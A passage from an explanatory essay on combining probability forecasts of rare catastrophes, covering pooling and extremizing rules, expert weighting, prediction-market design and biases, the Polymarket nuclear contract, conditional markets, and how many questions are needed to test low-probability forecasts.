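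Another reader of the essay gave the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying. This shows that equal weights are wrong when one forecaster is obviously mistaken. The example is less useful for forecasting extinction, because nobody can look up the true odds and the outlier may be the only person who has understood the problem.

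Tammet and colleagues also measured how much money the wrong rule loses, using simulated gamblers who bet on each forecast at even odds. When two forecasters held separate evidence, a gambler who used the mean had 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who multiplied the odds. Multiplying the odds lost almost as much when the forecasters held rival models. Averaging log-odds lost almost nothing with rival models, and a little less than the mean with separate evidence. It is therefore a reasonable default for ordinary questions, but the simulated events had middling probabilities, and the losses may be quite different for events with a chance of 1% or less.

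Counting how often the pooled forecast was on the correct side of 50% would not have revealed these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, the mean, the average of log-odds and the product of odds all fall on the same side of 50%. Almost every forecast of catastrophe is below 50%, so such a count can't show which rule is better. The choice of rule matters when a government will act at a probability of, say, 3% or 0.1%.

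### Pushing the pooled forecast further

In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the researchers found that their pooled forecasts scored better after they had pushed them closer to 0% or 100%. This is called extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the formula:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. If a is 2.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 89%, a forecast of 30% becomes 11%, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50%.

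One of the two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 1%, a forecaster can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by as many as 99. Two forecasters who misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions would say 0.1% and 9.2%. Their mean would be 4.6%, well above the best estimate. Extremizing the mean partly corrects this error, while the median and the average of log-odds largely avoid it.

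The other reason affects all three rules. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly give less extreme probabilities, so someone with a strong but incomplete case might say 60% instead of 80%. If everyone on a panel says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than any panelist. Each panelist has stated their own confidence correctly, but the group as a whole knows more than its typical member.

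Baron and colleagues looked for the factors that would have worked best on 80 two-outcome questions about world events. They grouped the forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question.

| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best factor | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

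The pattern fits the explanation. Medians need less extremizing than means because they avoid the first problem, and experts need less than non-experts because they are missing less information. But the researchers chose each factor after they knew the outcomes and scored it on the same questions, so a factor chosen in advance would probably have improved accuracy less. In a companion paper on 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters, Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the average of log-odds beat both the mean and the median, and that extremizing improved it further, though they had the same advantage of hindsight.

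Extremizing can also make a forecast worse. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls moving a forecast back towards the middle "anti-extremizing" and examines when to extremize and when to anti-extremize. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, in a mathematical model of forecasters with different information, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to harm it. For rare events, though, 50% is usually the wrong reference point.

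### Why the starting point matters for rare events

Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters who lack information move towards 50%. That is plausible for a question such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, which was one of theirs. Someone who knows nothing in particular about a rare disaster should move towards its base rate instead. Call the log-odds of the starting point b, the average log-odds of the panel m and the extremizing factor d. Then:

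pooled log-odds = b + d × (m − b)

For the five panellists, m is −4.12, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. With a factor of 1.5, measuring from 50% (b = 0) lowers the pooled log-odds to −6.18, or 0.2%. Measuring from a base rate of 1% (b = −4.60) instead raises them to −3.88, or 2.0%, about ten times the first result.

When d is 1, the starting point drops out and the formula gives the plain average of log-odds. Setting d to the number of forecasters gives the right answer if their evidence is entirely separate. For most panels, the right value of d is somewhere between the two.

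| Starting point | Factor of 1.5 | Entirely separate evidence (factor of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | About 1 in 900 million |
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 99.9% |

A lower starting point leads to a higher combined probability. If everyone began at 0.1% and four of the five ended up higher, those four must have found evidence of danger, and the rule adds that evidence together. If everyone began at 50%, the same final probabilities mean that all five found evidence of safety. The last column is an extreme case, since no real panel has entirely separate evidence, but it shows that five probabilities alone are compatible with almost any conclusion.

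Using a factor fitted to ordinary questions can therefore badly distort estimates of catastrophic risk. Baron and colleagues' factor for expert medians, 1.78, would lower the 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament to 0.2%. The AI experts would then seem less worried than the superforecasters were before any adjustment, purely because of a factor fitted to questions about elections and resignations.

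Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give a theoretical reason to measure from the starting point. For each pooling rule, they take the worst case of what each expert might know and compare the rule's improvement on the starting point with the improvement possible for someone who knew everything the experts knew. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, and taking the mean guarantees 33.6%. No rule that ignores the starting point can guarantee more than 36%, but moving the mean away from the starting point by a suitable factor guarantees 41.2%. The factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, for large groups.

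Their result applies to the plain mean, not to log-odds. Multiplying the mean's distance from a 1% base rate by 1.5 would raise the panel's mean from 7.3% to 10.5%. The same calculation with 50% in place of the base rate would give −14%, which is not a valid probability.

The guarantee also requires that each extra piece of information adds less the more one already knows. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden where this condition fails, two experts each see the result of a different coin toss and must estimate the probability that the tosses match. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Information about catastrophes can be complementary in the same way. A biologist may know that a dangerous virus is easy to make, and an intelligence analyst may know that a terrorist group is trying to make one. Neither fact is very alarming alone, and no formula can recover the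 combined risk from their two probabilities, so they would have to talk to each other.

Data from Metaculus support using a realistic starting point. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the mean had a Brier score of 0.122, the median 0.121 and the average of log-odds 0.116. Extremizing the log-odds away from 50%, with a factor based on Neyman and Roughgarden's, improved the score to 0.111. Extremizing away from 36%, roughly the share of the events that happened, improved it to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but this fairly small change in the starting point improved the score as much as extremizing away from 50% had. The base rate of a catastrophe is much further from 50% and much harder to agree on.

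Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this problem. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* looks for a rule for pooling two experts' forecasts that limits the worst possible error when the person pooling them knows neither the prior probability nor how the experts got their information. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* pools language models' forecasts by averaging either probabilities or log-odds, and learns each model's weight from its past forecasts. The second approach needs many resolved questions similar to the one being forecast, which do not exist for catastrophes.

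The organisers of a panel can instead collect the missing information when they ask for the forecasts. They could have each member write down a base rate before considering the details of the case, which would supply the starting point. They could also ask for reasons, to find out how much evidence the members share. *Tell Me Why* (2025), which studies how to reward people for giving reasons, also describes a method by Palley and Soll that asks each forecaster to predict the group's average. Someone who expects that average to differ from their own forecast probably has information that the others lack. Without such answers, the safest course for a rare event is not to extremize, especially when the panellists have discussed the question for months, because they will have exchanged most of their evidence.

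### Giving more weight to better forecasters

All these rules can use unequal weights. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score of the log-odds average from 0.130 to 0.116. This was a larger improvement than came from switching from the mean to the log-odds average.

The best-known method for weighting experts by accuracy is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field. The researchers know the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis and testing it with the seed questions.

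For every seed quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would average one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is a p-value, roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges are too narrow, scores about 0.006.

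Calibration alone would reward experts for giving ranges too wide to be informative, so the model multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the two experts above are equally informative, the first gets about 140 times the weight of the second. The researchers can also set a minimum calibration score and give everyone below it no weight. The final distribution is a weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

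Experts' results on seed questions are a good argument for testing them. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), they found that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies.

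That comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours the performance weights. Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008, questioned whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because they mostly consult experts about quantities that nobody will measure soon. Cooke and his colleagues replied with cross-validation, in which they set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Using more questions to set the weights makes it easier to tell the experts apart but leaves fewer for the test.

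The method has done fairly well in these tests. For a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that performance weights did somewhat worse on questions held back from the weighting, but still better than equal weights. Cooke says in Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* that he and Colson have shown the same kind of validity for the studies after 2006. Because Cooke invented the method, more tests by other researchers would be useful.

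Performance weights suit some parts of a catastrophe forecast better than others. SaferAI's cybercrime models need estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Researchers could write seed questions about similar quantities, but they couldn't write 20 about human extinction. Weighting the 2022 tournament's participants by their short-run accuracy would probably not have settled the dispute between the two camps, because they were about equally accurate. It might still have identified a few people whose forecasts deserved no weight on any subject.

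### When a panel splits into camps

A pooled figure is most misleading when a panel divides into two groups. Suppose 11 sceptics say 0.1% and 11 worried forecasters say 20%, roughly the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk. The mean is 10% and the average of log-odds gives 1.6%, but nobody on the panel believes anything close to either figure. The median is even less reliable here, because adding one sceptic would make it 0.1% and adding one worried forecaster would make it 20%. The median does work well when opinions cluster around the middle, and in the 2022 tournament it was more accurate than most individual participants on questions that have resolved.

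The split also matters for deciding what to do. Suppose everybody on another panel says 10%, and suppose again that a precaution would prevent the catastrophe at a cost of 3% of the loss. Both panels have a mean of 10%, so a government that must decide now should buy the precaution in either case. But if research could first show which camp was right, the government would have a reason to pay for it with the divided panel, though not with the unanimous one. It would then spend the 3% only if the worried camp was right, which would happen half the time, and would otherwise accept a 0.1% risk. Its average cost would fall from 3% of the loss to 1.55%, so the research would be worth up to 1.45% of the loss, or almost half the price of the precaution.

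A histogram of the individual answers preserves this information in little space. If forecasters want to stay anonymous, the organisers can publish the number of answers in each range, such as 0.1% to 1%, along with the size and median of each camp. They should also publish the pooling rule, preferably chosen before anyone sees the answers, since someone choosing it afterwards could pick whichever of 7.3%, 1.6% or 1% supports the conclusion they want.

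The organisers of the 2022 tournament published separate median probabilities of extinction from AI, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Pooling the two would have given 1.7% by the mean or 1.1% by average log-odds, and either figure would have hidden the eightfold difference between the groups.

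## Using prediction markets

A prediction market combines forecasts without anyone having to choose a pooling rule. People trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the price serves as the forecast. If the price is 3 cents, a trader who puts the chance of the event at 5% can expect to profit by buying, and one who puts it at 1% can expect to profit by selling. Selling amounts to paying 97 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

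On many exchanges, people trade through an order book, which lists everyone's offers to buy and sell. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell are 50 contracts at 3 cents and 200 at 5 cents. A buyer who wants 100 contracts takes all 50 at 3 cents and then 50 at 5 cents, for a total of $4. The latest price, which news reports usually quote, has now risen from 3% to 5%. In a busy market, somebody who disagreed would soon sell and push the price back down, but in a quiet one it could stay at 5% for weeks.

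### Hanson's market maker

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a way to run a market with very few traders. A sponsor funds an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. After the outcome is known, they receive a constant b times the difference between their logarithmic score and that of the forecast they replaced, or pay that amount if their forecast scored worse. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade in between.

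Traders don't have to think about scores, because the program turns them into prices for shares that pay $1. If it has sold Y shares in "yes" and N shares in "no", it calculates a cost function:

C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. The current price of a "yes" share is the rate at which C rises as Y rises:

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The odds p/(1 − p) are therefore e^((Y − N)/b), so the number of "yes" shares needed to move the price is b times the change in log-odds. These shares cost b × ln((1 − old price)/(1 − new price)).

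With b = 100, a trader who raises the price from 2% to 5% buys about 95 shares for 100 × ln(0.98/0.95), or $3.11. The trader makes about $92 if the event happens and loses the $3.11 if it doesn't. If 5% is the correct probability, the expected profit is $1.63, which would not pay for much research into a rare disaster. A trader who correctly moved the price from 50% to 80% in the same market could expect to make about $19.

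The sponsor can make research more profitable for traders by choosing a larger b, but the sponsor's possible loss grows in proportion. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the limit on that loss as b ln n for a market with n outcomes that starts with equal prices. For a yes-or-no question with b = 100, this is $69. To start the probability at 2% instead of 50%, the program counts 389 "no" shares as already sold. The sponsor's largest possible loss is then 100 × ln(1/0.02), or $391, which occurs if traders become certain that the event will happen and it does.

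Starting at 2% is still cheaper on average for a sponsor who thinks 2% is about right. If traders become certain that the event won't happen, and it doesn't, the sponsor loses only $2. The expected loss is at most 0.02 × $391 + 0.98 × $2, or about $10, compared with $69 from a 50% start. Most of the difference would go to the first trader, who could expect to make about $60 by moving the price from 50% to 2% without giving the sponsor any new information.

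### How markets compare with pooled forecasts

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities directly. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the results for more than 2,400 people and 261 world events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. However, team forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions. This is discouraging for catastrophe markets, because a warning is most useful years before the event.

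Those markets used order books. For the tournament's last season, the project switched to Hanson's market maker and ran separate markets and teams for superforecasters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, for 136 questions.

| Participants | Market | Pooled team forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
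| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The pooled forecasts were slightly better in both rows, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Using superforecasters improved accuracy by about 21%, even though the ordinary groups were more than three times as large. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so the bottom row is weaker evidence about markets than the top one.

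In the previous season, the project had randomly assigned 1,343 people to trade through either an order book or Hanson's market maker. The market maker produced more accurate prices, especially on questions with few traders, which Hanson had designed it to handle.

Outside the tournament, the advantage of markets has ranged from tiny to moderate. *Prediction Without Markets*, which covers several thousand sports and film events, reports that the Las Vegas betting market predicted American football scores only 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. The advantage was larger in the 2024 US elections. For 56 state and district contracts, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.040 for the exchange Polymarket and 0.041 for its rival Kalshi, against 0.046 and 0.053 for two models based on polls. But many of those contracts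 depended on the same national swing, so they amount to far fewer than 56 independent tests.

The tournament's traders also had three advantages that traders in a real-money contract on a distant catastrophe lack: they competed with play money, their questions were typically open for about three months, and they could enjoy their success whatever the outcome.

### Money tied up for years

A trader who sells an overpriced disaster contract has to leave money with the exchange until the deadline. Call the price x, the true probability p and the time to the deadline T years. The seller in effect pays 1 − x now for a contract that is worth 1 − p on average in T years. This is better than earning interest at a rate r elsewhere only if:

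(1 − p)/(1 − x) > (1 + r)ᵀ

The seller therefore gains only if x is above 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)ᵀ. By the same reasoning, a buyer gains only if x is below p/(1 + r)ᵀ. Nobody who plans to hold the contract to the end has a reason to correct a price between these limits. For a true probability of 1% and an interest rate of 4%, they are:

| Time to the deadline | Prices nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
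| One month | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| One year | 0.96% to 4.8% |
| Ten years | 0.68% to 33% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.05% to 95% |

The range extends mostly upwards because the seller puts up nearly all the money. At a price of 5 cents, the buyer ties up 5 cents per contract and the seller ties up 95 cents. A high price on a distant catastrophe may therefore mean only that nobody found it worthwhile to sell.

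Sellers can take their profit before the deadline if the price falls. But it will fall early only if other people sell too, and they face the same calculation. Each trader therefore has to predict what other traders will do as well as whether the event will happen.

The exchange could remedy this by investing the stakes and paying interest on them. If it pays everything traders could earn elsewhere, the range shrinks to the true probability of 1%. But small shortfalls add up over long periods. If the exchange pays 3.5% and traders could get 4%, the highest price that nobody gains by correcting is 1.5% for a one-year market, 5.7% for a ten-year market and 31% for a market that runs until 2100. Traders who would otherwise hold shares and expect to earn 7% a year would need a higher rate. An exchange could let them use an index fund as their stake, but they would still have to trust the exchange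 to exist in 2100.

Scott Alexander discusses another remedy in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post. An exchange would replace a single market lasting until 2100 with a chain of five-year markets, each paying out according to the price in the next. On its own, this doesn't help. If the true probability were 1%, the price in the last market could be as high as 18.6% without anyone gaining by correcting it. Traders in the preceding market would know they would be paid that price, so the price in their market could be as high as 33%, the same limit as for a single ten-year contract.

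Alexander's more useful suggestion is to let people bet on the range in which the next price will fall. Someone who knows that an event has a 52% chance when the market price is 50% would make only 4% in five years with an ordinary contract, but could double their money by picking the right range. The larger possible return makes small errors worth correcting despite the wait. These bets also reward people for predicting what later traders will think, so a mistake that traders expect to last could pass from one market to the next.

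### Winnings that lose their value

Discounting can leave the price of a catastrophe too high, but the effect of the disaster on money usually makes it too low. Suppose that each dollar is worth v times as much to a trader after the disaster as it would be without one, where v allows for the chance that the trader has died or the exchange has collapsed. A buyer at price x gains 1 − x dollars with probability p and loses x dollars otherwise. The buyer breaks even, in terms of what the money is worth to them, when:

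p × v × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives x/(1 − x) = v × p/(1 − p), so the odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by v. If the true chance is 10% and v is a tenth, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:90, and the contract trades near 1.1%. For extinction, v is zero, so the price is zero however likely extinction is.

Analysts could calculate the true chance from the price if they knew v. Without v, a price of 1.1% could reflect a true chance of 1.1% (if v is 1), 10% (if v is 0.1) or 53% (if v is 0.01). For a smaller disaster, v can be greater than 1. If the traders are mainly people who live near a reactor and would badly need cash after a meltdown, a dollar might be worth three times as much to them after one. They would then pay up to 2.9 cents for a contract on an event with a 1% chance, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

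A bet can avoid this problem if the person who doubts the disaster will happen pays first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any disaster, and Caplan collects only if money is still useful.

The terms are weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they seem. Caplan could have invested his $100 instead, and at 2% a year above inflation it would have grown to about $129 by 2030. He therefore breaks even if his chance of being repaid $200 is 129/200, which implies a 35% probability of extinction, compared with 50% if interest is ignored. For Yudkowsky, the bet is also a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card might accept it without expecting any disaster.

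Advance payment also works poorly for small risks. A lender who normally charges 4% a year for a ten-year loan, and thinks there is a 1% chance that extinction will prevent repayment, needs to charge only 4.1%. Ordinary doubts about whether the borrower will repay would hide a difference that small. Strangers on an exchange would also demand collateral, and a borrower who has to lock away $200 gains nothing from receiving $100. A house would be better collateral because its owner can live in it until the debt is due, but the bet would then be almost the same as a mortgage.

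Interest rates on existing loans might also reflect the risk of extinction. A lender who sees a 2% chance each year that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment should want about two percentage points more interest. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that low long-term interest rates showed that investors did not expect AI to cause either extinction or an economic boom in the next few decades. Bond markets have huge trading volumes, and an investor who expects others to become worried can profit from falling bond prices well before any disaster.

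Interest rates can reveal only large risks, however. The 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament is about 0.04% a year, and rates often move by more than that in a day. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because rates also go up when people expect to be much richer soon and so have less reason to save. Fear of a disaster that most people would survive could make them save more, which would lower rates. Low rates are therefore some evidence against a large, imminent risk of extinction, but they reveal little about a 1% risk or about most other catastrophes.

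### Thin trading and long shots

Most markets attract little money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, counted 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Their average volume was $108,866, but the median was $5,817 (*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, 2026). In a market that small, one careless or dishonest trader can set the price of an unlikely event, and other traders may earn only a few dollars by correcting it.

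People also tend to overpay for bets that are unlikely to win, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar on average. If all these purchases had been at 5 cents, this loss would mean that the events happened about 4% of the time.

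The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how researchers weight the trades. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, cheap purchases lost only 6.3 cents per dollar. When they grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in an election, and gave each group equal weight, cheap purchases gained 4.1 cents. The 95% interval around the loss of 19.3 cents includes zero because a few heavily traded events dominate the total. In politics, the category most similar to questions about war, cheap purchases lost money whether the researchers weighted by contract or by money.

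The evidence doesn't support the simple form of one possible explanation for the bias, that people avoid selling long shots because doing so locks up their money. On some Polymarket events, traders need less cash to sell because one stake covers several outcomes that can't all happen, yet losses on cheap purchases were no smaller there. These figures also group all prices below 10 cents, so a forecaster can't use them to work out how to adjust a price of 0.1%.

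A sponsor can pay for a deeper market. With b = 100,000 instead of 100, a trader who correctly raised the price from 2% to 5% could expect to make $1,630, which might pay for a few days' work. The sponsor's expected cost would be at most about $9,800 if the true probability was 2%, and its largest possible loss would be $391,000. This is cheap compared with most government research. But if the contract runs until 2100, or pays out only after money has lost its value, the larger reward may still not attract any traders.

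### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

In the early 2000s, the US government came close to running a market of this kind. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. Traders would have bet on military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on combinations of these.

The project's website gave examples of possible contracts, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan condemned the project as a plan to let people bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded, and John Poindexter, who ran the office behind it, soon resigned.

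Critics feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks or trade to mislead the government. The profit motive would have been weak in a market with small stakes. In the example with b = 100, an attacker who knew the event was certain and bought from 2% up to 5% would have made $92 and would also have alerted anyone watching the price. Deliberate deception is harder to dismiss, although anyone who recognises a misleading trade can profit by betting against it. Because the market never opened, it provides no evidence on how serious either danger would have been, but it does show that a forecasting method can be politically unacceptable to a government regardless of its accuracy.

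### Polymarket's nuclear contract

In November 2025, Polymarket listed an event called "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?". The event later had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026. On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket announced on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a detonation that year. It had deleted the post and archived the event by the next day, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026).

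The contract priced at 22% covered much more than a nuclear attack, though many readers probably took the figure as the chance of one. Under the rules in Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31*, a page of trading data, any nuclear explosion on Earth or in space counted, including tests and accidents, but a dirty bomb or a weapon that failed to explode did not. The outcome depended on "a preponderance of credible reporting". On the play-money site Manifold, the price of *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* was 2% in May. Different dates and traders explain some of the gap, but the wording alone could explain a lot of it.

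Trading was also thin. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Futurism, traders bet only $10,000 on the Friday before the attack on Iran but almost $244,000 the following Tuesday, bringing the total to more than $830,000. Most of this money was on contracts with earlier deadlines. Struct, whose totals are somewhat higher than those in the press, lists $139,000 and 365 traders for the year-end contract that produced the 22%, compared with $761,000 and 1,014 traders for the March contract. A contract with the same wording for 2025 had attracted about $3 million and 6,173 traders.

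Locked-up money can't explain a price this high. At 22%, a sceptic could pay 78 cents for a contract that would pay $1 in ten months if there was no detonation. If the true chance was 2%, the expected return was 26%, compared with about 3% from ten months' interest at 4% a year. Either traders thought a test or an attack was quite likely, or too few sceptics joined the rush of betting. Some may also have worried that Polymarket would cancel the contract. Without the order book for those days, outsiders can't tell which explanation matters most, so the 22% should carry little weight as an estimate of nuclear risk.

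Much of the public anger was about insider betting. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* describes a New York Times analysis that found more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 on an American strike, placed the day before the attack on Iran. ACDC examined bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. These won 14% of the time across all of Polymarket, but 52% in markets on military and defence events. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the group later identified 152 suspicious accounts that had won 97.2% of their bets on military markets and made $8 million. Unlike the 52%, that win rate may partly reflect how the group chose the accounts, since it was looking for people who had made a lucrative bet and then disappeared.

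Insiders make prices more accurate, so some economists would welcome them, but their information comes very late for forecasting a catastrophe. ACDC found that successful long-shot bets on military events increased sharply in the last twelve hours before a market closed, which is too late for most precautions. People who expect to lose to insiders may also stay away, which reduces trading for the rest of the year.

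An official who can decide when something happens has a worse incentive, because a bet could influence the decision. The risk depends on how much money they could win. The year-end nuclear contract was too small to tempt many people, but by the time of the attack, traders had exchanged more than $529 million on whether the United States would strike Iran. If a government made a nuclear market big enough to be accurate, it would also increase the amount that anyone able to order a test could win.

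US law already restricts such contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US exchanges, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has said regulated exchanges are "not allowed to do war markets". Polymarket listed its nuclear event on its international platform, which is outside those rules, although Americans often reach it by disguising their location, according to Futurism. Shortly before the removal, six Democratic senators had asked the CFTC to ban contracts tied to an individual's death, and on 3 March its chair, Michael Selig, said new rules were coming.

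In October, Polymarket removed another contract from its international site, on whether prosecutors would charge seven men accused of sexually assaulting or exploiting a student. ABC News' *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students* (2026) notes that the company's American exchange remained under the CFTC, which bans trading related to unlawful activity. Both removals followed a public outcry. This makes the most alarming contracts less dependable for forecasters, because an exchange may withdraw them just when events make people want to know the price.

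Rules meant to make such contracts more acceptable can also change what the price means. Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When he was killed, Kalshi applied a clause that settled positions at the last traded price instead of paying $1, so traders who had foreseen his death received only that price. Such a clause gives traders reason to ignore the chance that a leader will die, so the price is no longer the probability that the leader will lose power.

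### Why a conditional market can mislead

Governments care most about whether a policy would reduce a risk, and a conditional market appears to answer this directly. One contract pays if a catastrophe happens after the government adopts the policy. If the government doesn't adopt it, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money. A second contract covers the case without the policy. If traders price the first at 3.5% and the second at 1.5%, the policy appears to increase the risk.

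The policy could actually be halving the risk. Suppose the coming years have a 20% chance of being dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of being calm, with a 1% risk. The policy halves the risk in either case. The government can see danger coming, so it adopts the policy 80% of the time in dangerous years but only 10% of the time in calm ones.

| | Chance that the years are dangerous | Chance of catastrophe |
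|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the policy | 67% | 3.5% |
| Government doesn't adopt it | 5% | 1.5% |

Both prices are correct as conditional forecasts. They differ because the government acts mostly when it is worried, so traders infer from its action that the danger is high. Alexander describes the same problem with mask mandates, an example from a paper by Karger and colleagues. Governments impose mandates in bad outbreaks, so traders in a conditional market would forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks saved lives.

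The error would disappear if traders knew everything the government knew by the time it decided. In the example, they would know whether the years were dangerous, and the two prices would be 5% and 10% in dangerous years or 0.5% and 1% in calm ones. But governments deciding about nuclear weapons or pathogens usually have secret information, so this condition often won't hold for the policies that matter most here.

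Hanson's logarithmic market maker lets traders bet on catastrophe given the policy without changing the forecast of whether the government will adopt it. He proves that only the logarithmic rule has this property when there are at least three possible outcomes. If the liquidity parameter b is fixed, letting traders bet on all combinations of events doesn't increase the sponsor's maximum expected cost, though calculating the prices can become very hard. The government's choice can still reveal how worried it is.

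If the government promised to decide by lottery in a small share of cases, and the contracts paid out only in those, the prices would reflect the policy's effect. With the numbers above, they would be 1.4% with the policy and 2.8% without it, correctly showing that the policy halves the risk. But if the government used the lottery in 1% of cases, the exchange would cancel the trades in the other 99%, and a trader's expected profit would be a hundred times smaller. The government would also have to keep its promise when the lottery result meant leaving out a precaution that it believed could prevent a catastrophe.

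## Testing forecasts that cannot be checked in time

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% will eventually get a better Brier score than one who says 3%, but it can take a very long time. Suppose both answer n independent questions, the true probability is always p, and the less accurate forecaster always says r. That forecaster's score is worse by (r − p)² per question on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2|r − p|√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the number of questions has to be:

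n = 16p(1 − p)/(r − p)²

| True probability | Rival forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 400 |
| 3% | 1% | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4,000 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 90 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 680 |

With the 400 questions in the first row, the less accurate forecaster still has about a 2% chance of scoring better by luck. The last two rows use the median forecasts of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. The test needs more questions if the higher figure is right, because outcomes vary more when events are more common. With the logarithmic score, the first two rows would need about 580 and 840 questions, so switching to that score doesn't solve the problem.

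The questions also have to be independent, but disasters often share causes. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01, 400 questions would be equivalent to only about 80 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 100.

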